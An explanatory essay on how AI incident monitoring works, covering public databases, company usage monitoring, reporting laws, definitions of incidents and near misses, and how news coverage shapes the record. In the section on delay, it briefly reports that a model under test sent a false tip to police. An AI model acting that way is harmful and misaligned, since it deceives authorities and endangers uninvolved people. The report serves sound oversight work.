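# Where AI incident monitoring draws its boundaries and what falls outside them

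## The kinds of AI incident monitoring and the steps between an event and a record

AI incident monitoring is the collection and study of events in which an AI system caused harm or came close to it. The idea comes from industries such as aviation, medicine and nuclear power, which record what went wrong to prevent further accidents. The practice is new in AI, and its vocabulary is not yet settled. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) note in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* that the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly wealthy countries that drafts shared policy standards, was still calling "AI incident" an "emerging term" in 2024.

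Broadly, an AI incident is an event in which an AI system played a real part in harm, or nearly did. Almost no one uses a definition this broad. Each organisation that monitors incidents sets its own criteria for which events, companies and harms it will count. An event that meets those criteria is in scope for that organisation, even if no one there hears of it.

### Three kinds of monitor

Public databases collect and publish incidents that have already come to light, so that researchers and engineers can learn from them. The AI Incident Database relies on contributors who send in news articles and other documents, which human editors then turn into records. The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor uses language models to sort news coverage automatically. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, counted 1,460 incidents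 in the AI Incident Database and 9,218 in the OECD's monitor. These databases depend on public documents, such as court filings. For example, the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell filed an emergency bankruptcy motion that contained AI-generated legal errors, which Atherton and McGregor (2026) use in *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* to show editors how to write a title.

AI companies monitor how their own products are used, mainly to stop misuse and find faults. This usage monitoring covers conversations that journalists will never read. Sidhu and colleagues describe its usual layers. Filters and classifiers (programs trained to spot forbidden content) screen a system's inputs and outputs while it runs, slower classifiers examine whatever the quick ones flagged, and other programs periodically analyze aggregated logs. Companies can also learn about their users this way.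 In October 2025, OpenAI reported that about 0.15% of active users in a given week had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. Outsiders learn what each company chooses to disclose, and Mengesha and colleagues, who build on OpenAI's figure, note that by May 2026 there was no comparable one for Google's Gemini.

Regulators learn of incidents through laws that require someone to report them, so that a public authority can investigate and, if necessary, act. California's SB 53 applies to frontier developers, the few companies that train models above a computing threshold set in the law. They must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The EU AI Act uses the term "serious incident" and sets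 deadlines of ten days after a death and two days after a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. Such duties are still uncommon. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026), which leaves out the United States and China, has 105 entries on serious incident reporting. Only 27 are provisions that impose or recommend some kind of reporting, and the other 78 are confirmed absences of such provisions.

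A single system that did all of this would have conflicting purposes. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) reviewed nine safety-critical industries and found that systems rarely pursue both learning and accountability, because people who expect a fine for what they report tend to keep quiet. Accountability can still be useful. The paper cites a 2023 study by Kesari, which found that laws requiring companies to report cybersecurity incidents to a state's attorney general cut consumers' identity theft complaints by an average of 10.1%, perhaps because the laws deterred careless firms.

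### From a model to a system in use

In a hypothetical case, a developer publishes an open-weight model, so anyone can download its parameters (the numbers set during training) and run or alter the model on their own machines. A small software firm downloads it and trains it further on appointment letters, producing a modified copy, or fork. The copy can only produce text on its own, so the firm builds a scaffold around it, which is ordinary software that gives the model instructions, a memory and tools, in this case a clinic's calendar and email account. The model and scaffold together make an agent, a system that carries out a task in several steps and acts on other software along the way. The firm that supplies the system is the provider, and the clinic that uses it is the deployer.

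The agent has permission to cancel appointments without asking anyone. That permission is a hazard, a danger that has not yet produced an event. Suppose the agent then mistakenly cancels a heart patient's check-up. If a receptionist happens to notice and rebooks it, the clinic has had a near miss, an event that could readily have caused harm but did not. If nobody notices and the patient ends up in hospital, the event has caused harm.

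Monitors use different names for these events. The AI Incident Database calls a near miss a "near harm" and counts it as an incident, provided that something other than the system's own safeguards prevented the injury. It calls a hazard an "issue". The OECD's definition of an incident requires actual harm, so its monitor could include the receptionist's catch only as a hazard, a category for events that "could plausibly lead to an AI incident".

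### Four steps and their product

Suppose the patient does end up in hospital. Four things have to happen before the event becomes a record.

Someone must be able to observe the event. The patient and the clinic can, but the developer of the original model cannot, because the copy runs on machines it cannot access. Someone must also recognise that AI was involved. A missed check-up looks like a clerical slip, and the patient may not know that the clinic uses an agent. The event then has to fit the monitor's definition of an incident. Someone who knows about it must also have a duty or a wish to report it. The clinic may fear a lawsuit, the software firm may fear for its sales, and the patient may not know whom to tell. In a European Commission poll that Wei and Heim cite, consumers with a product problem took it to the retailer or service provider 81% of the time, and to a government agency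 only 10% of the time.

Mengesha and colleagues describe the same passage as a funnel with six filters, because they treat the survival of a written trace and the database's capture of the report as filters of their own. The arithmetic works the same way with four. Write O for "someone can observe the event", A for "someone recognises that AI was involved", D for "the event fits the definition" and R for "someone reports it". The share of events that end up on record is then:

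P(recorded) = P(O) × P(A given O) × P(D given O and A) × P(R given O, A and D)

Each factor is a conditional probability, the share of events that pass one step among those that passed all the earlier ones. In an invented example, half of all events are observable, someone recognises AI's role in 60% of those, half of the recognised events fit the definition, and someone reports 40% of the events that fit. Out of 1,000 events, 500 are observable, 300 are recognised, 150 fit the definition, and 60 are reported and reach the record.

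0.5 × 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.06

No single step in this example is terrible, and yet 94% of the events vanish.

Epidemiologists have long used the same calculation, usually in reverse, to estimate real cases from reported ones. If x is the probability that a case passes from one level of surveillance to the next, they multiply by 1/x, as *The burden of legionnaires’ disease in Belgium, 2013 to 2017* explains. *Measuring underreporting and under-ascertainment in infectious disease datasets* (Gibbons, Mangen and colleagues, 2014) gives the example of a disease in which 90% of infections cause symptoms, 60% of people with symptoms seek care, and 55% of those who seek care appear in the official figures. About 30% of infections are therefore reported, so each reported case represents roughly 3.4 infections. In the invented AI example, each record would represent nearly 17 events.

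The real multipliers can be much larger. In *Foodborne Illness Acquired in the United States*, Scallan Walter, Cui and colleagues (2025) estimate that there are about 39 Salmonella illnesses for every one that a laboratory confirms. They assumed that the surveillance network they used misses no confirmed case, because it seeks out laboratory results itself. On that assumption, all the losses come earlier, when sick people do not see a doctor or give no sample, or when the laboratory does not test for the bacterium or fails to detect it. A stricter duty on laboratories to report would then add no cases.

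The same holds for any chain with one very weak step. If the last factor in the invented example fell from 0.4 to 0.01, as might happen where nobody has a duty to report and everyone involved has a reason not to, the share of events on record would fall to 0.0015, or 1.5 in 1,000. Perfect observation would double that to 3 in 1,000. Making all of the first three steps perfect would raise it to only 10 in 1,000, because a product of probabilities can never exceed its smallest factor. With the first three steps at their original values, restoring the last factor to 0.4 would bring the share back to 60 in 1,000. A company could therefore build excellent detection software and add almost nothing to the public record if the last step stayed this weak.

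An average across all events also hides large differences between kinds of event. According to Mengesha and colleagues, the biases at the various steps "compound multiplicatively", and they tend to favour the same events. For example, a shocking reply from an American chatbot goes viral and the company issues a statement. A credit-scoring model that penalises certain postcodes in a non-English-speaking country harms many people slightly, and none of them has the money to pursue it. If events like the first are twice as likely as events like the second to pass each of four steps, they are sixteen times as likely to be recorded.

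Public health researchers can estimate how many cases are lost at each step between an illness and a record because they survey the population directly and compare the results with official reports. The same comparison is not possible for most AI harms because figures on how many people use a system, and how they use it, either do not exist or are not public.

### Excluded events and unseen events

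An event can be missing from a record because a rule excludes it, or because it was in scope and nobody saw it. The two causes call for different remedies, but readers cannot tell them apart from the record alone.

The receptionist's catch is missing from any list of "serious incidents" under the EU AI Act because that definition covers realised harm and leaves out near misses. Even if the clinic kept better logs, the catch would be recorded only under a new definition or by a second monitor with a wider one. Changing a definition can have a substantial effect. Wei and Heim report Kesari's finding that in American states whose breach-notification laws exempted encrypted data, companies did not report thefts even when the thief had also taken the encryption key. In states that closed the loophole, consumer complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1%.

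A broader definition would not help with the hospitalised patient, because the case would already qualify for the AI Incident Database. Someone has to see the harm and connect it with the agent, and the remedies are logs, complaint channels and more sources of reports. Automated detection alone is not enough. In one analysis of failures in generative AI cloud services, cited by Sidhu and colleagues, people rather than automated monitors reported 38.3% of the incidents. Engineers watch such services closely, and harm to a stranger at the far end of a supply chain is presumably harder to catch.

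Delay can hide an event too. In July 2026, a model that Anthropic was testing sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police. As Hoefer (2026) recounts in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, the company detected this only in late September, and the police learned of it in early October. Before the company detected it, no change to reporting rules could have produced a report, because nobody there knew about the tip.

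Gaps in the record often arise both because events go unseen and because they are out of scope. Mengesha and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database for cases in which a chatbot encouraged suicidal thoughts or self-harm, or failed to discourage them. They found 12 matching entries for 2025, some of them tests or general warnings rather than individual cases. They calculated from OpenAI's figures and estimates of chatbot use that about 4 million such conversations took place in the United States that year. The estimate is rough because it assumes that other chatbots behave like ChatGPT, but no plausible correction would close the gap. Many of the conversations are unseen because they are private. Many others would be out of scope even if an editor read them, because a bad answer with no documented consequence is not an incident under the database's rules.

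The two causes also reinforce each other. A company has little reason to build tools for finding events that no one will ask it about, so events that a definition excludes tend, over time, to go undetected as well.

### Why aviation and medicine collect near misses

Near misses are the clearest example of events that some monitors exclude and others want. The argument for collecting them is that many near misses usually precede a serious event and share its causes. *The Safety Action Feedback and Engagement (SAFE) Loop*, a study of incident reporting in hospitals, states both points as premises. Near misses are also far more common than major harms, so an organisation that waits for major harms learns slowly, and only after patients have been seriously harmed. In one hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, 82% of reported safety incidents did no harm and fewer than 1% did major harm.

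Aviation has separate terms for events that cause harm and events that only could have. The AI Incident Database's *Defining an “AI Incident”* gives the example of a small cockpit fire, which is an "incident" if the crew quickly put it out and an "accident" if it burns them in the process. The aviation industry archives both, and the AI Incident Database took this practice as its model.

Collecting near misses depends on people choosing to report them. American aviation encourages this by having NASA, which does not regulate airlines, run the Aviation Safety Reporting System. NASA removes names from the reports, and with certain exceptions the regulator cannot use them to punish anyone. The system has received more than two million reports since 1975. A railway version, also run by NASA, attracted only 23 of about 800 companies. Wei and Heim doubt that AI developers, who compete fiercely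 and guard their technical data, would join more readily.

Sidhu and colleagues found no widely adopted system for AI near misses as of mid-2026. In October, three US agencies, including the National Institute of Standards and Technology, published voluntary guidance on incidents during the training and evaluation of AI agents. According to Hoefer, it defines a "control near-miss" as an event that created a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of an incident without becoming one, and it sets up channels for developers to report such events to the agencies.

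## How public databases decide what counts as an incident

The AI Incident Database began in 2018 as a spreadsheet, and its maintainers needed a word for its entries. *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports* (McGregor, 2026), a talk by the director of the organisation behind the database, lists the words they rejected. "Accident" and "failure" did not cover intentional harm, "hazard" and "vulnerability" were "not event-y", and "recall" and "crash" were too specific. They settled on "incident", and the preference for events still largely determines what the database includes.

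Computer scientists and philosophers had never agreed on what artificial intelligence is, so the AI Incident Database adopted what it calls an "adaptive criteria", a set of rules that editors extend as they meet hard cases. The current rules are in version 2 of the editors' guide, which Atherton and McGregor published on 1 October 2026.

### The five-question test

The guide defines an incident as an "alleged harm or near harm event" that affects people, property or the environment and in which an AI system "is implicated". The definition includes the word "alleged" because editors record what public sources claim, in cautious language, without ruling on whether it is true. They ask five questions to decide whether a news story or court filing describes an incident.

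Public databases first look for a specific event. An editor should be able to say what happened, to whom and in what setting. A traceable series of occurrences can qualify, but a trend or a general risk cannot.

The source must then establish that an AI system was involved, but it need not identify the exact model. A system can include sensors, databases, human operators and office routines, so a legal research tool and the drafting process around it count as one system.

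The third question concerns cause and is what lawyers call a but-for test. An event is out of scope if the harm would "probably have occurred in substantially the same way" without the system's output, action, omission or delegated authority. The system does not have to be the only or main cause, or to malfunction. For example, a voice-cloning tool that works perfectly is implicated when a fraudster uses it to impersonate someone's grandson.

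Whether a harm would have happened without the AI system is always partly a guess, because nobody can rerun history without it. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) concedes that the answer can be unattainable even in principle. It also discusses the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities wrongly accused families of fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. It is hard to say which of those families officials would have accused anyway. It is easier to show that the AI system made the difference when it does something a person would be unlikely to do, such as inventing a court case, than when it takes over a decision that people were already making badly.

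Fourth, there must be harm or a credible near harm. The guide defines harm broadly to include psychological, financial, reputational, political and environmental damage. The threshold is also fairly low. A court filing that lawyers later corrected or an unjustified account suspension can qualify, but annoyance cannot, even if many people share it.

Finally, editors judge whether the evidence is adequate. One source is enough if it supports the essentials and the editor can express the remaining doubt without turning the record into speculation. Editors may later reclassify or remove a record, for example if new reporting shows that a supposed deepfake may be genuine footage.

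### What editors normally leave out

Atherton and McGregor list kinds of material that editors should presume to be out of scope:

- forecasts, thought experiments and other speculation without an event
- general criticism of a product or technology
- benchmark failures, errors and fabrications that stay inside testing or private drafting
- security demonstrations that nobody has exploited and that did not nearly cause harm outside the demonstration
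- routine outages and poor performance
- stories in which AI is only a label, a funding goal or the intended use of some data
- aggregate claims that editors cannot resolve into identifiable events

A source in any of these categories can still qualify if it documents a concrete event that passes the causal and harm tests. For example, an outage that interrupts emergency care would be an incident.

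Several of these exclusions depend on what happened after the fault and have little to do with its severity. If a lawyer's AI tool fabricates a precedent and a colleague catches it in the draft, this is a product error or an issue under the guide. If the fabricated precedent reaches a judge, it is an incident, even if the firm withdraws the filing. Similarly, a deceptive video made for a laboratory demonstration is usually an issue, but it becomes an incident if someone sends it to investors to defraud them. The database can therefore help a court learn how fabricated citations affect its proceedings, but it can't show how often legal tools fabricate them, because most of the fabrications that lawyers catch in time are out of scope.

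### When a safeguard works

The database counts a near miss only if something outside the system prevented the harm. Editors can record a near harm if a robot moves dangerously until a nearby worker cuts the power, but usually not if the robot detects its own abnormal movement and shuts down, because a built-in safeguard contained the problem.

There are sensible reasons not to count every chatbot refusal as a near harm. A chatbot that refuses a dangerous request is doing what its developer intended, and no team of editors could write an entry for every refusal. Atherton and McGregor likewise warn editors not to treat every blocked attack as a near harm.

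The cost is that the record says nothing about how hard the safeguards are working. Let N be the number of times in a year that a system starts to do something dangerous, and let s be the share of those occasions on which its own safeguards stop it. The number of events that could enter the database is then:

N × (1 − s)

Suppose the robots in one factory make 100 dangerous movements a year and their safeguards stop 90% of them. Robots in a second factory make 10,000, and their safeguards stop 99.9%. Ten a year get past the safeguards in each factory, so the two records could look identical. But if the safeguards in both factories failed for a week, the first could expect about two dangerous movements and the second about 190. An insurer or inspector would want to know the total number of dangerous movements, including those the safeguards stop, but only the operator or manufacturer is likely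 to have it.

Aviation defines incidents differently. According to the AI Incident Database, an aviation incident is any case in which the risk of an accident substantially increases, regardless of what later reduced that risk.

It can also be unclear what is outside the system. Under the guide, human operators and organisational routines can be part of an AI system, yet the worker who cuts the robot's power is an external factor. The receptionist who happened to notice the clinic agent's mistaken cancellation is clearly external too. But if the clinic employed someone to check every cancellation before it took effect, that person would seem more like a built-in safeguard. If so, the mistakes she caught would be out of scope, and adding the check would remove the clinic's near misses from the public record.

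### The OECD's definitions

Perset and Aranda (2024), in *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms*, set out the OECD's definitions, which came from an international expert group and drew on a review of more than 30 existing frameworks, standards and laws. An AI incident can be a single event, a series of events or a "circumstance". The development, use or malfunction of an AI system must have led, directly or indirectly, to at least one of four types of harm:

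- (a) injury or other harm to people's health, including their mental health
- (b) disruption of critical infrastructure
- (c) violations of human rights, or of laws protecting fundamental, labour or intellectual property rights
- (d) harm to property, communities or the environment

The categories are broader than they look. Disinformation, hate speech and harm to a person's reputation come under (c), while financial loss and harm to an organisation's reputation come under (d). Election interference may fall under (b) or (d), depending on whether a country regards elections as critical infrastructure.

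A hazard is something that could plausibly lead to one of these harms, including AI-related risks and near misses. The OECD also defines more severe grades, from serious hazards and serious incidents up to "AI disasters", which disrupt a community or society and may exceed its capacity to cope. It lets each country decide what counts as serious and which grades to address.

This definition covers earlier stages of a system's life than the AI Incident Database's does. Development alone can cause an incident, and Perset and Aranda give the example of training a model on proprietary information in breach of copyright. The causal link is also looser, because the definition includes harm caused "indirectly" and doesn't require that the harm would not have happened without the system.

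The OECD's monitor uses language models to classify a summary of each event and then each news article about it. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* explains that the event takes the most common label among its articles. If a model first labels an event an incident (actual harm) but then classifies two of its three articles as hazards (potential harm), the event becomes a hazard. An event's label can therefore depend on what journalists chose to emphasise.

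The OECD has also designed a form that anyone can use to report an incident, including governments, companies and members of the public. In *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*, Perset, Aranda and Rispal (2025) collected 88 possible criteria from four sources: the AI Incident Database, the OECD's own monitor, its portal for product recalls and its scheme for classifying AI systems. They kept ten that appeared in at least three of the sources and added 19 that they considered essential. Of the resulting 29 criteria, which fall under eight headings, seven are mandatory.

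| Heading | Criteria |
|---|---|
| Incident metadata (9) | Title\*; description\*; how the AI system relates to the incident\*; who is submitting the report\*; supporting material\*; date of first known occurrence; country; name and version of the system; organisation that developed or deployed it |
| Harm details (4) | Severity\*; type of harm\*; amount of harm; whether someone used the system in an unintended or wrongful way |
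| People and planet (3) | Who was affected; effects on human rights; which of the OECD's AI principles are relevant |
| Economic context (4) | Industry; business function; link to critical infrastructure; breadth of deployment |
| Data and input (1) | Link to the training data |
| AI model (3) | Link to the model; usage rights; interaction of several AI systems |
| Task and output (2) | The system's task; its highest level of autonomy |
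| Other information (3) | Action taken; steps to reproduce the incident; anything else |

The third criterion replaces a yes-or-no causal test with several options: direct cause, contributing factor, failure to act, overreliance or misuse, human error, and a system that works as intended but breaks the law. These options give an analyst more information than a finding that AI was implicated.

Oddly, the form's mandatory fields do not include the date, the country, the name of the system or the company behind it. Someone would need these details to tell whether two reports describe the same event. Perset and colleagues wanted the form to be short enough for anyone to complete, and expected some users of the framework to make more fields mandatory.

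### The same cases under both sets of rules

Examples from the AI Incident Database's guide show where the two approaches differ. The right-hand column is an interpretation of the OECD's definitions, not the OECD's own judgment.

| Case | AI Incident Database | OECD definitions |
|---|---|---|
| An automated vehicle is in a collision | Incident | Incident |
| A robot moves dangerously until a nearby worker cuts the power | Incident (near harm) | Hazard |
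| A robot detects its own abnormal movement and shuts down | Usually not an incident | Arguably a hazard |
| A paper shows that a class of models is vulnerable to a theoretical attack | Issue | Hazard |
| Ordinary access controls fail and a company's AI programme exposes employee data | Out of scope | Arguably an incident |

The collision is easy to classify because it is a discrete event with visible damage. The exposed data is harder. AI was the purpose of the programme but played no part in the leak, which counts against including it in the AI Incident Database. The OECD's wording accepts an indirect link, so the company could be said to have violated its employees' privacy rights while developing an AI system. Whether the self-stopping robot counts as a hazard depends on the word "plausibly" in the OECD's definition. The OECD makes no exception for safeguards, so anyone who thinks the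 shutdown might have failed would classify the malfunction as a hazard.

Near misses, such as a robot that a worker stops before it causes harm, matter most when comparing the two databases. The AI Incident Database groups them with harms, while the OECD's monitor groups them with risks such as a theoretical attack described in a paper. Mengesha and colleagues counted 5,312 hazards in the OECD's monitor, but neither that figure nor the AI Incident Database's total of incidents shows how many were near misses. A labelling scheme on the AI Incident Database's platform, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, does separate harms, near misses and issues, but it covered only 214 of more than 750 incidents when Paeth and colleagues wrote in 2024.

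A third public collection, AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic and Automation Incidents and Controversies), has a broader scope than the other two. It describes its subject as "incidents and controversies driven by and relating to AI, algorithms, and automation". Under that description, an entry need not involve AI or a harmful event, so a public row over a simple formula for allocating school places could presumably qualify. Sidhu and colleagues note that the repository also includes events that could cause harm.

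### How issues and variants came about

The AI Incident Database originally had one category, so editors had nowhere to put reports that did not describe an incident. Within two years of its public launch in November 2020, the database had more than 300 incidents and a backlog of reports that seemed important but did not fit. *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (McGregor, Paeth and Lam, 2022) gives examples from this backlog, including a story about a Chinese "AI prosecutor" said to press charges with 97% accuracy, where the harm had not happened yet. Another report described how small changes to street signs could fool image-recognition software, but nobody had exploited the weakness.

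The hardest case involved at least nine reports about facial recognition at Israeli checkpoints for Palestinians. Editors held them back until someone could point to a known misidentification. McGregor and colleagues considered the view that the system's mere existence violates Palestinians' rights to privacy and non-discrimination. But this might not meet the causal test, because the soldiers might impose much the same harm without the software. The OECD's later definition might have made the reports easier to include, since a "circumstance" that violates human rights can be an incident without any single misidentification.

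McGregor and colleagues added a second category, the "issue", for an alleged harm "that has yet to occur or be detected". They modelled it on computer security, where a public catalogue lists known vulnerabilities so that engineers can fix them before anyone breaks in. They also thought it might encourage openness if countries began to punish companies for hiding incidents. A company could disclose a problem first, without conceding that it was an incident, and argue about the classification later.

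"Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants" introduced "variants" to deal with repetition. If a facial recognition system misidentifies people every day for the same reason, writing a full record each time would overwhelm the editors. A variant is a separate event that involves the same system, similar causes and similar harms as a known incident. Editors can attach it to the original record with much less work. The paper also proposed identifying each variant by a database code, the incident number and the variant number, in that order, so that researchers could still cite each event.

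Even when they use variants, two careful editors could count different numbers of incidents from the same news. Reports about automated vehicles often lack the technical detail that editors would need to tell one crash from another. One record that Paeth and colleagues cite concerns a federal investigation into Tesla's Autopilot after more than a dozen fatal accidents. Under the current guide, editors should normally confirm all three similarities before they call something a variant. They may also give it its own full record if grouping would hide a distinct actor, place or official response.

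In 2024, Paeth and colleagues expected the OECD's term "hazard" to prevail and planned to align the database's "issue" category with it. Version 2 of the guide still uses "issue". Renaming the category would not be enough to align the two systems, because the database would still classify near misses as incidents, while the OECD would classify them as hazards.

Version 2 keeps the distinctions between incidents, issues and variants. Its main change to what a record covers concerns coordinated campaigns. An influence operation can now have one record for the whole campaign and another for a single deepfake within it, if the deepfake has its own date, victim or consequences. Atherton and McGregor tell editors not to create a record for every post, but anyone adding up incidents may still count some harm twice. Version 2 also adds labels for harmed interests, including privacy, environmental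 quality and the reliability of information, which help when individual victims are hard to name. It adds labels for AI agents and coding assistants too, with a warning that marketing language does not prove that a product is an agent.

The guide's aggregate-harm rule looks stricter than the practice in 2024, when editors indexed some society-wide effects as incidents. A study that reports a pattern without identifiable events is now classified as an issue rather than an incident. Older records do not automatically change, because the guide applies by default to new entries and those that editors are actively revising. A rise or fall in the count over several years may partly reflect a change in the rules. The OECD has a similar problem because it switched to language models in November 2024 and has been reclassifying its older entries with the new method.

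### Whether to insist on an event

The best argument for a strict event test is that it produces records people can compare. An event has a date, a place and someone who was harmed or nearly harmed, so an editor can tell when two newspapers are covering the same collision and attach both articles to one record. A warning that deepfakes threaten online dating is much harder to count, because it could be one hazard or one for every dating site.

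Events are also easier to check than possible harms. An editor can confirm that a collision happened, but people will disagree about what "could plausibly lead to" harm because the phrase sets no fixed threshold. Each entry also takes an editor's time, which limits how many a database can include. McGregor warns that misuse of AI is already "approaching an infinity", and a list of possible misuses would be longer still.

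Even comparable incident records do not provide accident rates. Atherton and McGregor caution researchers against using incident counts to compare the safety of AI systems without good figures for how much people use each one.

The main objection to the strict test is that it can delay a warning until somebody has been hurt or nearly hurt. At the checkpoints, a misidentification had to become known before the reports could count as an incident. The people best placed to know of one were presumably those operating the system, and they had little reason to publicise it. A strict event test can therefore give operators considerable influence over whether their systems appear in the record. The same objection applies to the altered street signs, because a carmaker could test its software against them at once and would learn little more by waiting for a crash.

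The issue category partly answers this objection, because people can now search the database for these warnings. But issues do not receive an incident ID, the standardised record in which editors identify the date, the harmed parties and the companies involved. A researcher who downloads the list of incidents to study facial recognition will miss systems that have no documented victims yet. The OECD's monitor gives hazards the same kind of descriptive data as incidents and lets users filter for either, which makes early warnings easier to find. But its hazard category can include both a near-collision and a concern about the future raised in a newspaper.

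McGregor has proposed that people specify the type of incident, such as an AI security, safety or misuse incident, instead of just saying "incident". That could let each field follow its own practices. Security engineers already share information about vulnerabilities before anyone exploits them, and companies have a commercial interest in doing so. Sharing information about accidents is harder, because anyone suing a company can use its records of its product's failures as evidence.

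## How news coverage, language and country affect what is recorded

An event can meet all of the AI Incident Database's inclusion criteria and still not appear in it, because someone has to publish an account of the event and someone else has to find that account and submit it. The OECD's monitor uses software to find and add accounts, but it depends just as heavily on someone publishing them.

### From an article to an incident record

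Anyone can submit a source to the AI Incident Database through a web form, which asks for the source's address, title, author, date and full text. Editors call the source a "report" and keep it separate from the incident record it supports. Atherton and McGregor explain that an editor first files the report and then looks for an existing record of the same event. If there is one, the editor adds the report to it. If not, the editor writes a new record. Editors add any later lawsuit or regulator's notice about the event to the same record.

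Each new record starts from a "baseline report", the public source that best establishes what happened. Editors prefer an official document, such as a court filing or a recall notice, followed by independent journalism with clear sourcing. They accept a first-hand social media post if it is the only direct evidence and an editor can preserve or corroborate it. Between equally good sources, they choose the earliest one that is not behind a paywall. In the earlier example of the clinic whose agent cancelled a heart patient's check-up, the clinic's logs might be the best evidence, but editors could use them only if somebody made them public.

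Most submissions come from a small group of people. By spring 2026, 123 named contributors had sent 4,932 of the database's 5,866 submissions (84%), an average of about 40 each, according to Mengesha and colleagues. Most contributors send in articles they happen to come across rather than searching systematically, though some set up keyword alerts or use language models and Google Translate to find stories in other languages.

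*Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (Agarwal and Nene, 2025) examined the 657 incidents in the database in May 2024. Seven submitters accounted for 70% of them, including Daniel Atherton, who co-wrote the editors' guide and had submitted 23% of the total. The most common source was the Guardian, with 143 reports, followed by the Verge with 95 and the New York Times with 94. The Washington Post, Wired, Vice, Reuters and the BBC came next. All eight publish mainly or entirely in English.

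All reports in the AI Incident Database were originally in English, but it now accepts other languages. According to its post on multilingual reporting, the site labels each report with its original language and machine translates it. The database has no fixed list of outlets or languages, so an article in a Swahili newspaper is as eligible as one in the Guardian if someone reads and submits it. The guide advises editors to search local outlets and use non-English terms "when feasible".

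Paeth and colleagues point out that reporters sometimes merge several incidents into one larger story, such as one about a long-running disinformation campaign, and leave out the details an editor would need to record each incident separately. The editor can then record only the campaign as a whole.

### The OECD's automatic feed

The OECD's monitor currently draws its stories from Event Registry, a service that processes more than 150,000 news articles a day and groups those about the same occurrence into an "event". The monitor retrieves only events with an AI-related tag, such as "machine learning", "facial recognition" or "self-driving car". An article about unfair benefit decisions that never mentions the algorithm behind them would presumably not get such a tag, so the monitor would miss it. The OECD is developing a way for the public to make submissions and also plans to add court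 rulings and regulators' decisions.

About 1,000 tagged events arrive each day. A small language model discards those that seem unrelated to incidents or hazards, and a larger one checks the rest. The OECD's methodology puts the number of incidents and hazards that remain at about 10 a day in one place and an average of 30 a day in another. The lower figure is closer to the roughly 330 a month that the monitor added in 2025, according to Anti-Corruption Report's *From CEO Deepfakes to AI Slop, AI Incident Tracking Ramps Up*.

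Another model then writes each event's summary and fills in details such as the country and the type of harm. It works from three articles by different outlets, chosen according to each outlet's ranking in its own country. This gives a leading newspaper in a small country a better chance of being chosen over a much larger American one. The ranking affects only how the monitor describes an event, not which events enter the feed.

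To avoid duplicates, the software finds the ten existing entries whose summaries are most similar to the new one, and a model decides whether the new entry belongs with any of them. The monitor collects articles about an event for four days. It is likely to record later articles as a separate event, which is a problem because journalists often return to an AI incident months or years afterwards, when there is a lawsuit or an investigation.

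The effect on counts can be large. Mengesha and colleagues searched the monitor for chatbot conversations about suicide and self-harm and found 77 matches for 2025. Only three individual cases remained after they removed duplicates and general articles about the trend. The AI Incident Database had 12 matches for the same year, but these included six individual cases.

The OECD describes its sources as "reputable international news outlets", but its methodology does not list them or their languages. Not all of them are in English. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) merged records from the three main public databases, including a 2021 record based on articles in Greek. That record's identifier indicates that it came from the OECD's monitor.

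The count in a news-based monitor may rise just because journalists are writing more about AI. In May 2026 the OECD noted on its incident monitor's website that incidents seemed to be getting more media attention, but had fallen as a share of all AI news.

### Databases built on other databases

MIT's AI Incident Tracker gets its incidents from the AI Incident Database, so it is not an independent source. A language model reads the database's reports and classifies each incident by type of risk, possible cause and severity in ten categories of harm. This makes the records much easier to search and compare, but it does not add any events. An incident in Lagos that never reached the database would also be missing from the tracker. MIT warns users that the reports are voluntary and that the data inevitably has some sampling bias.

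Suppose the tracker shows that people misusing AI caused 40% of severe incidents. That figure covers only severe incidents that someone reported publicly and a contributor then found and submitted. If contributors find deepfake scams more easily than medical errors, the tracker will overstate the share caused by misuse, even if its model classifies every record correctly.

The same selection affects academic studies that draw on incident databases. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (Jiao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) covers 1,331 incidents involving children. The OECD's monitor supplied 1,143 of them, or 86%, while the repository AIAAIC supplied 141 and the AI Incident Database 47. The study's findings about how AI harms children therefore largely reflect what the OECD's news feed contains. Events outside the English-speaking world can get in through international news coverage. For example,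 the paper cites Reuters for a 2023 case in which students in the Spanish town of Almendralejo used an app to make fake nude images of their classmates. Researchers abroad would have been less likely to learn of an equally serious case that only a local newspaper covered.

Combining databases can also introduce duplicates. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026) pooled 9,705 entries from the same three sources to study how organisations respond to incidents. It did not remove duplicates across databases, so a famous incident could be counted three times and an obscure one only once.

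### Events that never become news

Private financial losses are an obvious gap. OECD's *From deepfake scams to biased AI* describes a woman who gave 830,000 euros to scammers after deepfake videos convinced her that she was in touch with Brad Pitt. The size of the loss and the film star's fame presumably helped the case get news coverage. France alone recorded more than 130,000 online scams in 2023, and journalists can have covered few of them. The OECD does not say how many of those scams involved AI, and many victims would not know whether theirs did.

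Companies rarely fill this gap. Allmendinger and colleagues compared public incidents with the filings that American-listed companies must make to the Securities and Exchange Commission. These filings have to mention risks that a reasonable investor would consider important. For 1,901 incidents, the researchers could check filings from both before and after the event. The companies reported fewer than 2% of these incidents, and in half of the cases their filings did not mention the relevant type of risk either before or after the event.

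Some of this silence is reasonable, since the filings exist to protect investors and many AI harms cost the company nothing. The study also began with incidents that were already public, so it can show how seldom companies confirm what journalists have found, but not how many incidents companies know about that journalists don't.

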